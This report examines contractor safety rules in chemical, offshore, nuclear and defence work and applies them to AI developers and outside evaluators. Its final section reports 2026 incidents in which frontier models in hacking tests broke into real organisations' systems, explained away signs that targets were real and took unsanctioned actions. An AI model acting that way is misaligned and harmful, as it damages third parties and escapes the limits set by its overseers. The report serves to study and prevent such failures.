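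The exceptions apply only if the pilot is the "sole individual performing all necessary functions" for safe operation, a condition quoted in the blog post *Single Pilot SMS Concerns*. An operator that employs a mechanic as well as a pilot would therefore not qualify. It would get official guidance on applying the rule in a small business, but would have to meet every requirement. The EU Code, by contrast, offers its simplified roles to companies with up to 749 employees.

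### A developer with 40 employees and one with 4,000

Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train equally capable models. One has 40 employees and yearly revenue of $30 million, and the other has 4,000 employees and yearly revenue of $5 billion. The smaller company, unlike the larger one, can use the EU's simplified roles and doesn't need a published framework in California or New York.

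The table shows one sensible way to assign the roles. For the smaller company it goes a little beyond the EU minimum.

| Role | 40 employees | 4,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Oversight | One board member who is not a manager | Risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Head of research | Heads of research and product, with managers below them |
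| Support and monitoring | Head of operations, who also runs security and legal work | Chief risk officer with a separate staff |
| Assurance | Outside reviewer who reports to the board | Head of internal audit, with outside auditors |
| Managing contractors | The manager who uses the work; head of operations approves safety-related contracts | The manager who uses the work; chief risk officer's staff review safety-related contracts |

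The head of operations can combine monitoring with legal work and security because neither job involves releasing a model quickly. The chief executive could also run product development, which is common in start-ups. The head of operations would then be monitoring their own boss, so they would need direct access to the board member responsible for oversight.

If the head of research also did the monitoring, it would no longer be an independent check. The person who wanted to release the model would decide whether the tests were good enough and report on them to the board. It would be just as bad for a founder to be chief executive, direct the research and oversee risk on the board, because nobody with authority would be left to disagree.

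Contractors are a bigger part of the smaller company's safety work. It probably rents all its computers, buys most of its labelled data and has no testing team of its own. The researcher who ordered a set of training environments can best judge whether they are any good, so they should manage the supplier day to day. A bad test result can delay the researcher's own project, so the head of operations should choose the testing firm, set the timetable and receive the full report. The board member should receive it too, so that the head of operations is not the only judge of a test they commissioned. Someone at the company also has to know enough about hacking to judge the testing firm's work.

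The smaller company can more easily meet the EU Code's requirement that independent evaluators not depend financially on the developer, because a company of 40 people is unlikely to be a testing firm's main customer.

The larger company can more easily lose track of its contractors. Six teams may buy data from the same labelling firm without knowing that the others do, and each may treat a bad batch as a one-off. The company needs a shared list of suppliers and their failures, and the chief risk officer's staff are a natural choice to keep it.

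### Do small developers need full separation?

The argument for making small developers separate every role is that the danger depends on the model, not the size of the company. In aviation, larger companies tend to pose larger hazards, because a company with one pilot can fly only one small aircraft at a time. But a thief who copies the weights of a capable model can do the same damage whether 40 people trained it or 4,000. A small team also has fewer people to spot a mistake, and they may find it harder to object to a release if they are close friends or own shares in the company.

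The main argument against full separation is its fixed cost. Suppose it requires a chief risk officer with two staff and a head of audit with one. Those five people would make up 12.5% of the smaller company's workforce and about 0.1% of the larger one's. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the small technology companies ACT represents considered some of the AI Act's obligations disproportionate. Those obligations apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act with different duties, so the report is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

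The salary argument is weak for frontier developers, because a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can almost certainly afford five more employees. Finding them may be harder, since few people know enough to challenge a frontier research team and larger companies also want to hire those people.

Aviation's approach of dropping what is pointless in a small organisation and keeping what controls the hazard seems better. A developer with 40 employees doesn't need a board committee or an audit department, but to operate safely it does need a monitoring executive from outside research. The EU Code should state that condition as clearly for SMEs and SMCs as it does for other developers.

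There is very little evidence on either side. No published study seems to have measured what the Code's roles cost a small developer, or whether developers that separate the roles have fewer incidents. The FAA's extension may show whether formal safety management helps small operators, but those operators have until May 2027 to comply. According to Italpress, the EU's new SMC rules will require the Commission to report within five years on how the size limits affect administrative burdens, but that report will cover other laws and won't focus on safety.

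## What high-hazard industries require of firms that use contractors

Chemical plants, offshore drilling companies and nuclear operators all give contractors dangerous work, and regulators have spent decades deciding what these companies must do when they use contractors. The rules differ in detail, but most require the same steps.

Suppose a chemical plant needs a welding firm to repair a pipe beside a tank of flammable gas. Before hiring a firm, the plant checks the firm's accident record. It then tells the firm what is in the tank and what to do if the alarm sounds. The two companies agree who does what. For example, plant staff might drain and seal the pipe, and the welders might test the air before they start. The plant controls who enters the area, and someone supervises the job. Afterwards the plant evaluates how the firm performed and keeps a record for managers who consider hiring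 it again.

Most of these steps exist because each company knows things the other doesn't. For example, the plant's staff know what is in a tank, and the contractor's welders know how far sparks fly. Several of the rules followed accidents in which nobody had combined what the two companies knew.

### Pasadena and the rules for chemical plants

On 23 October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. Employees of a maintenance contractor, Fish Engineering and Construction, had been clearing a blocked pipe beneath a reactor. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reported in 1990 that only one valve had separated the open pipe from the reactor's flammable gas. Somebody had connected the valve's air hoses the wrong way round, so it could open when it was supposed to close. More than 38 tonnes of gas escaped and caught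 fire within about two minutes.

Phillips' corporate rules required a second barrier whenever anyone opened such a pipe, but the plant's procedure for this job left it out. The contractor's crew could have followed that procedure exactly and still had only one valve between them and the gas. OSHA also found that the plant did not properly enforce its permit system for dangerous work.

OSHA had begun work on a rule for such plants after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, so Pasadena was not its only cause. The explosion did draw attention to contractors, though, and in 1990 Congress told OSHA to make sure that they received appropriate information and training. The rule that OSHA issued in 1992 has a separate part on them. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR is the US government's online code of regulations), gives the client six duties:

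- obtain and evaluate information about a contractor's safety performance and programmes when selecting it
- tell the contractor about known fire, explosion and toxic-release hazards related to its work
- explain the relevant parts of the emergency plan
- control the entry, presence and exit of contractors in the areas the rule covers
- periodically evaluate whether contractors are meeting their own duties
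- keep a log of injuries and illnesses among contractors' workers in those areas.

The contractor has duties too. It must train each worker to do the job safely, explain the hazards and the emergency plan, and record how it checked that the worker understood. It must make sure its workers follow the site's safety rules. It must also tell the client about any unusual hazard its work creates and any hazard it finds.

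Other parts of the rule contain some of the most useful protections for contractors' workers. The client must have safe work practices for jobs such as opening pipes, which the crew at Pasadena was doing, and these practices apply to both its own employees and the contractor's. Before restarting a process it has changed, the client must inform and train the contract workers whose jobs the change affects.

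The contractor part covers maintenance, repair, major renovation and specialist work on or next to a hazardous process. It excludes cleaning, catering, deliveries and other supply services that do not affect process safety. A parallel US rule on preventing chemical accidents, reproduced in J. J. Keller (2024), covers and excludes the same work. The rule does not require the client or the contractor to write down which of them will do what, and it does not define "periodically".

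European law is less specific than US law. The EU's Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Annex III requires operators to involve subcontracted personnel who matter for safety, and to include subcontracted activities when they look for major hazards. They must also give emergency training to everyone who works on the site, including "relevant subcontracted personnel". The annex has no checklist for selecting or evaluating contractors, so operators have more freedom than in the United States to design a procedure that suits their site, but inspectors have fewer specific requirements to enforce.

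### Deepwater Horizon and the rules for offshore drilling

An offshore well involves more companies than a pipe repair. At the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, BP was the operator, so it designed the well and made the main decisions. Transocean owned the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and supplied most of the crew. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement that was meant to seal the bottom of the well.

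On 20 April 2010, BP's managers on the rig and Transocean's crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the well and checking whether it rose again. It did, which pointed to a leak, but they settled on another explanation and treated the test as a success. Gas reached the rig that evening and exploded, killing 11 people.

The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded in 2011 that better management by all three companies would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. It found that Halliburton had sent BP laboratory data showing that a cement mix very similar to the one used in the well was unstable. The commission found no sign that Halliburton pointed out what the data meant, or that anyone at BP asked about them.

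In September 2014 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, assigned BP 67% of the fault for the Deepwater Horizon blowout, although BP had hired specialists for both the rig (Transocean) and the cement (Halliburton). He assigned 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. These percentages are shares of legal fault, not measures of how much each company's actions physically contributed.

American regulators had been considering mandatory safety management for offshore operators since 2006. According to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2024), they proposed in 2009 to require only four of the thirteen elements in an American Petroleum Institute (API) standard: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and the condition of equipment. The proposal left out safe work practices, the element that covers choosing and checking contractors.

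After the explosion, BOEMRE, the agency then in charge, decided that the system would be most effective if it included the whole standard. It published the rule nearly six months after the accident, according to Safety+Health's *Final rule requires oil rig safety management systems*. In 2013 its successor, BSEE, added four elements, including a right to stop dangerous work.

The current version, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, covers anyone who performs work for the operator, apart from cleaners, caterers and similar services. It requires more than the chemical rule in several ways. The operator must ensure that each contractor has its own written safe work practices, and the two must agree in writing on safety and environmental policies before work starts. The operator must also document that each contract worker has the knowledge and experience to do the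 job, and must tell contractors about all known hazards at the facility, even slips and falls.

Before a job begins, the crew's supervisor writes an analysis of its steps and hazards, and everyone taking part signs it. Anyone on the facility, including a contractor's employee, may stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal".

One person at each facility must hold "ultimate work authority", the final say over what happens there. If facilities are joined for an operation, such as a drilling rig attached to a platform, one person must have authority over all of them. The person with ultimate work authority decides when stopped work can resume. On the Deepwater Horizon, command passed between a drilling manager and the ship's captain depending on what the rig was doing. Coast Guard investigators thought that confusion about who was in command might have delayed the attempt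 to disconnect the rig from the well.

An operator can meet some of these duties without much effort. Under BSEE's *Guidance on the Development, Implementation and Maintenance* of these systems (2011, expired 2016), a contractor did not need its own safety management system. An operator could check a contract worker's competence by setting a test, reviewing the worker's training and job history, watching the person work or holding a documented interview. Operators could decide how often to hold "periodic" evaluations, although BSEE would check whether the interval was adequate. A signed letter was enough to document the agreement on safety policies.

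### Interface agreements

An interface agreement is a document in which the client and the contractor state which of them performs each safety task where their systems meet, such as reading a pressure gauge. A general commitment to good practice could leave these tasks unassigned. The Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body, has published guidance on writing interface agreements, with examples. A short post by netzero2050 explains that companies use them because many incidents result from poor communication between companies working at the same site, often on the same task.

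In drilling, API's *Well Construction Interface Document Guidelines* (2013) describe a document that aligns the operator's safety management system with the drilling contractor's working practices. The two companies use it to exchange information about the well and how the rig operates.

For a well like Macondo, such an agreement might require the cement company to explain each laboratory result it sends, and might name the engineer at the operator who has to accept or reject the mix. It might also state in advance what reading counts as a failed pressure test and who can declare the test passed. The crew could still misread a gauge, but they would find it harder to explain away a bad reading if the agreement had already defined failure.

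Problems can also arise when both companies have reasonable procedures. Maritime Magazines' *New RP 75 Training Supports a Safer Offshore Future* gives the example of a contractor whose job plan relies on a checklist it has used for years. The checklist is sound, but the operator's system now requires controls designed for the risks of that platform, and a standard checklist does not provide them. The platform's supervisor has to notice this and delay the job.

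The fourth edition (2019) of API's *Recommended Practice 75*, the industry standard behind the American rule, similarly extends safety management systems to contractors and subcontractors. BSEE (2025) planned to update the rule to cite this edition instead of an older one.

### Do the offshore rules work?

Evidence from the offshore rule's first decade is mixed. BSEE analysed 50 audit reports on operators' safety systems, covering late 2020 to late 2023. Most of the deficiencies fell under four of the seventeen elements, including the one on safe work practices and contractor management. Earlier audit rounds had found much the same pattern. BSEE concluded that progress on these four elements had stalled, while twelve of the others had improved.

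The typical working drilling rig had not been included in an audit for several years, if ever. Operators are likely to depend most heavily on other companies' crews at drilling rigs, so the audits may have missed many of the worst contractor problems. When auditors found faults, operators often made superficial fixes, such as correcting a document or restocking protective equipment. BSEE blamed this partly on the rule, which emphasises documentation more than managing risk as a whole.

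These figures count faults in management systems rather than accidents, and they cannot show what would have happened without the rule. But they show that a company can have a procedure for contractors, mostly follow it and still manage them badly. Repeating the same checks does little to fix this. Marine News (2014) reported "audit fatigue" among contractors, some of which faced up to 25 audits a year from different operators.

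In July 2026, the Department of the Interior's order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged the regulator, BSEE, with the bureau that manages offshore leases. The government had separated the two after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Existing safety rules remain in force. The order attributes the disaster mainly to failures by companies, but Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that critics believe the merger reverses an important reform.

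### The intelligent customer in nuclear power

Chemical and offshore rules focus on the contractor's competence, while nuclear rules also cover the client's. Suppose a reactor operator hires an engineering firm to calculate whether a cooling pipe would survive an earthquake. The firm's report looks thorough, but the firm has assumed too weak an earthquake. The operator could check the firm's safety record, training and insurance and still miss the error. It needs its own engineer who knows how strong an earthquake the calculation should use.

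*Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2), a 2016 standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear safety standards, holds an organisation responsible for safety even when it contracts out work. The organisation must understand what it is buying, keep the competence to specify it, and be able to assess whether what it receives meets the safety requirements. The standard also calls for arrangements to qualify, select, evaluate and oversee suppliers, and it covers products and equipment as well as services.

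The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation calls a client that can do this an "intelligent customer". Under its guidance to inspectors, such a client should know why it needs a contractor, specify the work, supervise it, and review the result technically before, during and after its use. The capability has to belong to the organisation and not just to one employee. If the only engineer who understands earthquakes resigns, the operator can no longer judge that part of its contractors' work.

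Keeping this expertise is expensive, which partly defeats the financial purpose of outsourcing. A client may also have hired a contractor because it has no specialists and cannot find any. The client would need fewer people than the contractor, since checking a calculation usually takes less work than doing it, but its checkers may need to be just as good.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 shows what can happen when a client cannot or does not judge the work it has bought. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot-air duct close to a fuel tank. All 14 people on board died.

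The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case that was supposed to identify dangers like this one. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the work on the ministry's safety case between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the ministry managed the contract, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

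*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the loss of the Nimrod aircraft XV230. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it presented the safety case as finished, and it did not tell its customer how much was missing. The safety case included the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230, but the assessment of that hazard was badly wrong.

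Two other organisations could have caught this. According to Haddon-Cave, the ministry's team gave the task to someone too junior, without proper supervision, and signed off the work when it should not have. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and supported the sign-off without reading the reports it was meant to check. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

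The expert author, the client managing it and the independent adviser each seem to have relied on the others, though this arrangement would have looked sound on an organisation chart. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter and "home-grown", meaning written mainly by the people who operate the equipment. Outside specialists can still do analysis, but writing the argument forces the operator to understand it.

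AI developers have also begun to write safety cases. A developer that hired a consultancy to write its entire safety case could end up like the ministry, with a long document that nobody on its staff could defend.

### Where the rules differ

The table compares the main duties. A blank in the Seveso or IAEA column means only that the Seveso annex or the IAEA supply-chain requirement sets no specific duty on that point. National law or other parts of the same standard may set one.

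| Step | US chemical plants | US offshore drilling | Seveso III, Annex III | IAEA supply-chain requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Evaluate safety performance and programmes | Evaluate safety record and environmental performance; check that written work practices exist | | Qualify and select suppliers |
| Share hazards | Fire, explosion and toxic release; emergency plan | All known hazards at the facility | Emergency training for relevant subcontracted staff | |
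| Agree who does what | No written agreement required | Documented agreement on safety policies before work starts | | Client specifies scope and standard |
| Control access | Yes | Yes | | |
| Supervise | Contractor makes sure its workers follow site rules | Operator verifies that contractors follow its system; anyone can stop dangerous work | | Client oversees suppliers |
| Evaluate | Periodically | Periodically | Operator monitors its own safety system | Client assesses what it receives |
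| Keep records | Injury log; contractor's training records | Injury log and evaluations of contractors' safety policies for 2 years; audits for 6 | | |

The American rules are the most useful to someone about to manage a crew. The IAEA's requirement is better suited to work like the Nimrod safety case, where the danger is a wrong answer and no contractor has to enter a hazardous area.

### Research on subcontracting and accidents

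*The Global Expansion of Precarious Employment, Work Disorganization, and Consequences for Occupational Health* (Quinlan, Mayhew and Bohle, 2001) reviewed 93 studies of insecure or outsourced work in industrial countries. In 76 of them, such work was associated with worse health and safety, measured by injuries, disease, exposure to hazards or knowledge of safety duties. More than 25 of the studies covered outsourcing, and well over 90% of those found a harmful association.

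A count like this gives a small survey the same weight as a large one and doesn't estimate how much outsourcing raises the risk. The studies also measured different things in different jobs. A more basic problem is that companies often outsource the most dangerous tasks, so contractors' workers could have more accidents even if outsourcing had no effect.

After the Pasadena explosion, OSHA commissioned research on the chemical industry, and the economist James Rebitzer used the resulting surveys of workers in *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995). He found that contract workers had more accidents than plants' own employees, and that training and supervision seemed less effective when the contractor provided them than when the plant did. Plants had a legal reason not to supervise contract workers closely, because doing so could make them liable as an employer.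 The surveys relied on workers' own reports from a single point in time, so Rebitzer could not rule out that the two groups differed in other ways.

*Factors Associated With Fatal Mining Injuries Among Contractors and Operators* (Muzaffar and colleagues, 2013) examined a decade of injury reports from American mines. The odds that a reported injury was fatal were 2.8 times as high for contractors' employees as for the mine operators' own. This doesn't mean that contractors' employees were 2.8 times as likely to die at work, because if contractors report fewer minor injuries, a larger share of the injuries they do report will be fatal.

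All three works concern harm to workers. For most AI contracts, the question is whether dividing work between companies makes a major accident more likely, and the evidence on that is thinner. Milch and Laumann's literature review, *Interorganizational Complexity and Organizational Accident Risk* (2016), identified four ways in which involving several companies might raise the risk: financial pressure, disorganisation, diluted competence, and differences between the companies. Much of the research they found consisted of interviews and case studies, which can explain how an accident might happen but can't show how often subcontracting causes one.

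Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of outsourced and in-house operations, and investigators seldom report on contractors who did the job well. The case for contractor rules therefore rests mainly on accident investigations and on plausible explanations of how using contractors could lead to accidents. This is reasonable support for cheap measures such as sharing hazard information, but weaker support for anything as costly as taking all the work back in-house.

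### How far the comparison with AI holds

Knowledge of hazards is split between companies in AI much as it is in other industries. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people in the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a classic failure to bring knowledge of risks together. In AI, the firm that builds a training environment may know that its automatic grader is easy to fool, while only the developer sees what the model has learned from it. The American chemical rule requires contractors to report any hazard they create or find, and a developer could copy this requirement into its contracts.

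Interfaces between companies are a problem in AI too. Kroll and colleagues, like Dobbe, stress that accidents can occur when every component works as specified. A labelling firm might follow its instructions and prefer the more helpful of two answers, while the developer counts on those labels to teach caution. Neither company has broken their agreement, because it didn't mention caution. Kroll and colleagues also warn against accepting a manufacturer's word that failure is unlikely. They cite Boeing, which argued that a system's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe on the 737 MAX, even though important details differed.

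The comparison is weaker for measuring hazards. OSHA's rule applies to a process with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas in one place, and the plant's operator can tell a welder exactly what the gas is and how it burns. Nobody can describe a new AI model's hazards that precisely. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that scores on capability tests are only proxies for hazard. Estimating a risk also requires knowing who might misuse the model, against what target and by what route.

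Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine estimates of probability with guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can offer few such guarantees, because training fits a model to data and produces no blueprint that an engineer could use to work out how the model will behave. A plant can show a contractor that it has sealed a pipe, but a testing firm that fails to make a model do something dangerous has not shown that the model can't do it.

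Kroll and colleagues are more confident that AI resembles older technologies. They reject the idea that AI is so new that safety methods must start from scratch, and they criticize research on catastrophic risks from hypothetical future systems. The two papers are closer on contractors than this suggests, because a developer can decide who reads a test report even if nobody can calculate a model's risk.

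The lack of hazard measures also makes it harder to choose a contractor on its record. A plant can ask a maintenance firm for its injury rate, but a labelling firm has no comparable figure for how often its errors have made a model less safe. A developer would therefore have to build its own record, for example by inserting questions with known answers into the work and keeping the results.

The chemical rule would also exclude some companies that it should cover if developers copied it literally. It applies to contractors who work on or beside a dangerous process and leaves out many suppliers. A firm that supplies labelled data can shape how the model behaves even if it never enters the developer's offices or logs in to its computers. The IAEA's approach fits better because it covers any product or service that may affect safety.

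Selection works only if the client has a choice. Very few companies can supply enough computing power to train a frontier model, and few testing firms have the expertise to judge one. A developer that dislikes its cloud company's safety record may have no better alternative. Developers have more choice in labelling, where SOMO counted almost 500 companies, although far fewer may be able to supply specialists such as virologists to grade a model's answers. Where developers have little choice, they have to rely more on detailed agreements and on being intelligent customers themselves.

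AI also changes much faster. A chemical plant has to update its hazard analysis at least every five years, but five years ago ChatGPT did not exist. If a developer evaluates a contractor every year or two, each evaluation may be out of date almost immediately because the contractor has moved to a different model for a different purpose.

Duties triggered by a change are easier to carry over to AI developers because they do not depend on a fixed schedule. Both American rules require the client to review a change before making it, and to inform and train the affected contract workers before work restarts. Whenever a developer gives a testing firm a more capable model, it could similarly explain what is new, check whether the existing precautions are still enough, and keep the model switched off until both companies agree on the answer.

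## Outside safety testers and the 2026 evaluation incidents

In 2026, models from four frontier AI developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests that one outside firm, Irregular, built. The models were supposed to attack made-up companies on offline machines, but the machines were connected to the internet, and neither Irregular nor its clients noticed for months.

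### Why developers use outside testers

Developers run many safety tests themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company also uses outside partners because they offer more varied tests than it could build alone and because they assess its models independently.

Irregular's hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises. The tester invents a company, builds a small network to represent it and hides a piece of information, the flag, on one of the machines. The model has to break in and find it. Irregular was founded in 2023 and has only about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Its tests have nonetheless informed the release of models from several of the largest developers.

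Testers need different amounts of access for different jobs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, want developers and testers to agree on what they mean by black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A tester with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while a tester with white-box access can also examine the weights. A hacking test can work with black-box access, but the tester usually needs the model without its safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get.

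Anthropic releases its Claude models with misuse monitoring and with classifiers, which are filters that block requests and answers involving things like malware. It switched these safeguards off for the Irregular tests to measure what the underlying models could do, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic believes the safeguards would have blocked the break-ins, so switching them off was safe only if the test environment was properly sealed.

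Attackers can also target testers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a lot of its credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time, but warn developers not to let security worries obstruct important tests.

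### One testing firm and four developers

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. That day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. The search covered 141,006 runs. By 24 July Anthropic had found six in which a model had got into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

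In the affected runs, models looking for the flag broke into real systems, mostly with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It blamed this error on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Its total is now four incidents and seven runs, all in tests that Irregular had built.

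Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Globes reported that Meta also learned of its own case from Irregular and promised a full report once it had the facts.

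Google's incidents involved the same contractor. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' incidents were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. Constantin argues that the incidents are about supplier management rather than model capabilities, because they came from one badly configured test environment and not from four companies separately losing control of their models.

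Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. That is mostly right, but the models' behaviour mattered too. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

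### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes heavy time pressure. The firm typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and has about 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. Anthropic found that each of its affected runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The longest would therefore have taken about half of a 72-hour turnaround, leaving little time for anyone to read the records. The turnaround is also far shorter than the EU Code's 20 working days.

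Irregular usually checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real business, but in this case it missed a little-known website. It had given the models the correct internal addresses for their target, and nearly all the models stayed inside the simulation. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually happened after hundreds of steps. It says ordinary security software doesn't help much in spotting them, because the records of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make.

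The two companies' accounts don't quite match. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic counts three different scenarios in its first three incidents. Both could be right if several scenarios shared the same faulty network settings, which would fit what Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

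### The checks that nobody made

Several fairly ordinary checks could have prevented the Anthropic incidents or revealed them much sooner. The table lists the checks that Anthropic and Irregular have acknowledged, along with others that follow from their accounts.

| Missed or inadequate check | Who could have made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Record in writing whether the test has internet access | Anthropic and Irregular together | Each misunderstood the other; Irregular now plans clearer documents on each test's setup |
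| Try to reach the internet from the test machines before the first run | Irregular; Anthropic could have asked for proof | The connection stayed open until July |
| Compare invented names with real websites, and repeat this before each test | Irregular | It made an initial check, which missed the real site |
| Confirm that the model can reach its target | Irregular | In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after losing or failing to reach its target |
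| Let the model give up | Whoever set up the run | One model tried to quit and couldn't |
| State which systems the model may attack | Anthropic, which describes the prompt as its own, with Irregular's help | The prompt set no limits on where to look |
| Monitor network traffic during the test | Either | Neither did this well enough to notice |
| Review the records afterwards | Either | Anthropic found the January incident in August |

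SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to leave the exercise before it attacked a real machine.

Testing the connection would probably have been the most valuable check, because it would have worked however rarely the models misbehaved. Reading records protects much less against something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a few hundred at random would almost certainly have missed all six.

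An interface agreement, like those used offshore, would have listed internet access as a separate item and required someone at each company to confirm it. But Irregular could have signed in good faith and still been wrong, so the agreement would also have needed to name the person who tests the connection.

Anthropic had the expertise to be an intelligent customer for these tests. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had relied largely on a single protection, the configuration of the test environment, which in these tests a contractor had set up.

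### Who took responsibility

Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is close to what aviation means by accountability. Anthropic presented this commitment as part of a "blameless" review, which looks for causes without punishing individuals. This is a sensible way to investigate, because people are more likely to report mistakes if they don't expect punishment.

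People can still be put in charge of fixes after a blameless review, but Anthropic named no owners or deadlines in its July plan for wider monitoring, better investigation tools and more rigorous checks on vendors. Irregular also named none in its plans for more manual review, a new internal team and better documentation. Anthropic had made several improvements by the end of August, so the missing deadlines may not have mattered much. But it is still unclear which executive would be accountable for another badly prepared outside test.

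The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reported that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, also criticized how Irregular described the incidents. He accused it of "marketing spin" and of using ambiguous language to make several break-ins sound like one. Irregular's post gave no total for the number of real systems that models had attacked. Whether there was one break-in or several matters to prospective clients, because a faulty setting is quick to fix, but failing to notice it through repeated break-ins during work for several clients suggests that the firm's monitoring was also inadequate.

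### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had connected its test to the internet on purpose. AISI is also a government body, and it gets access to models under voluntary agreements with developers, as Country News notes, so it isn't a contractor in the usual sense.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

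AISI's mistake in this case was to keep using a setup that it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models. Change reviews in the chemical and offshore industries are meant to catch this kind of error. An interface agreement would not have caught it, because everyone involved understood that the internet connection was on, and the agreement would have recorded this without anyone objecting.

Some of the other causes resembled those in the Irregular case. AISI had told the models which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. Errors in some of the prompts also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules.

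AISI noticed the problem much faster than Irregular or its clients. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI was partly lucky, because the alert came from general security monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the test. One of the models had set off the alert by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A less conspicuous model might have gone on for longer.

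AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after detecting it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

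### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models after the July incidents. It restarted them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic published on 31 August:

- Isolation: tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The only outside connection is to the model itself. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.
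- Checks before the test: the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the test environment and then try to escape from it, under close human supervision. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution.
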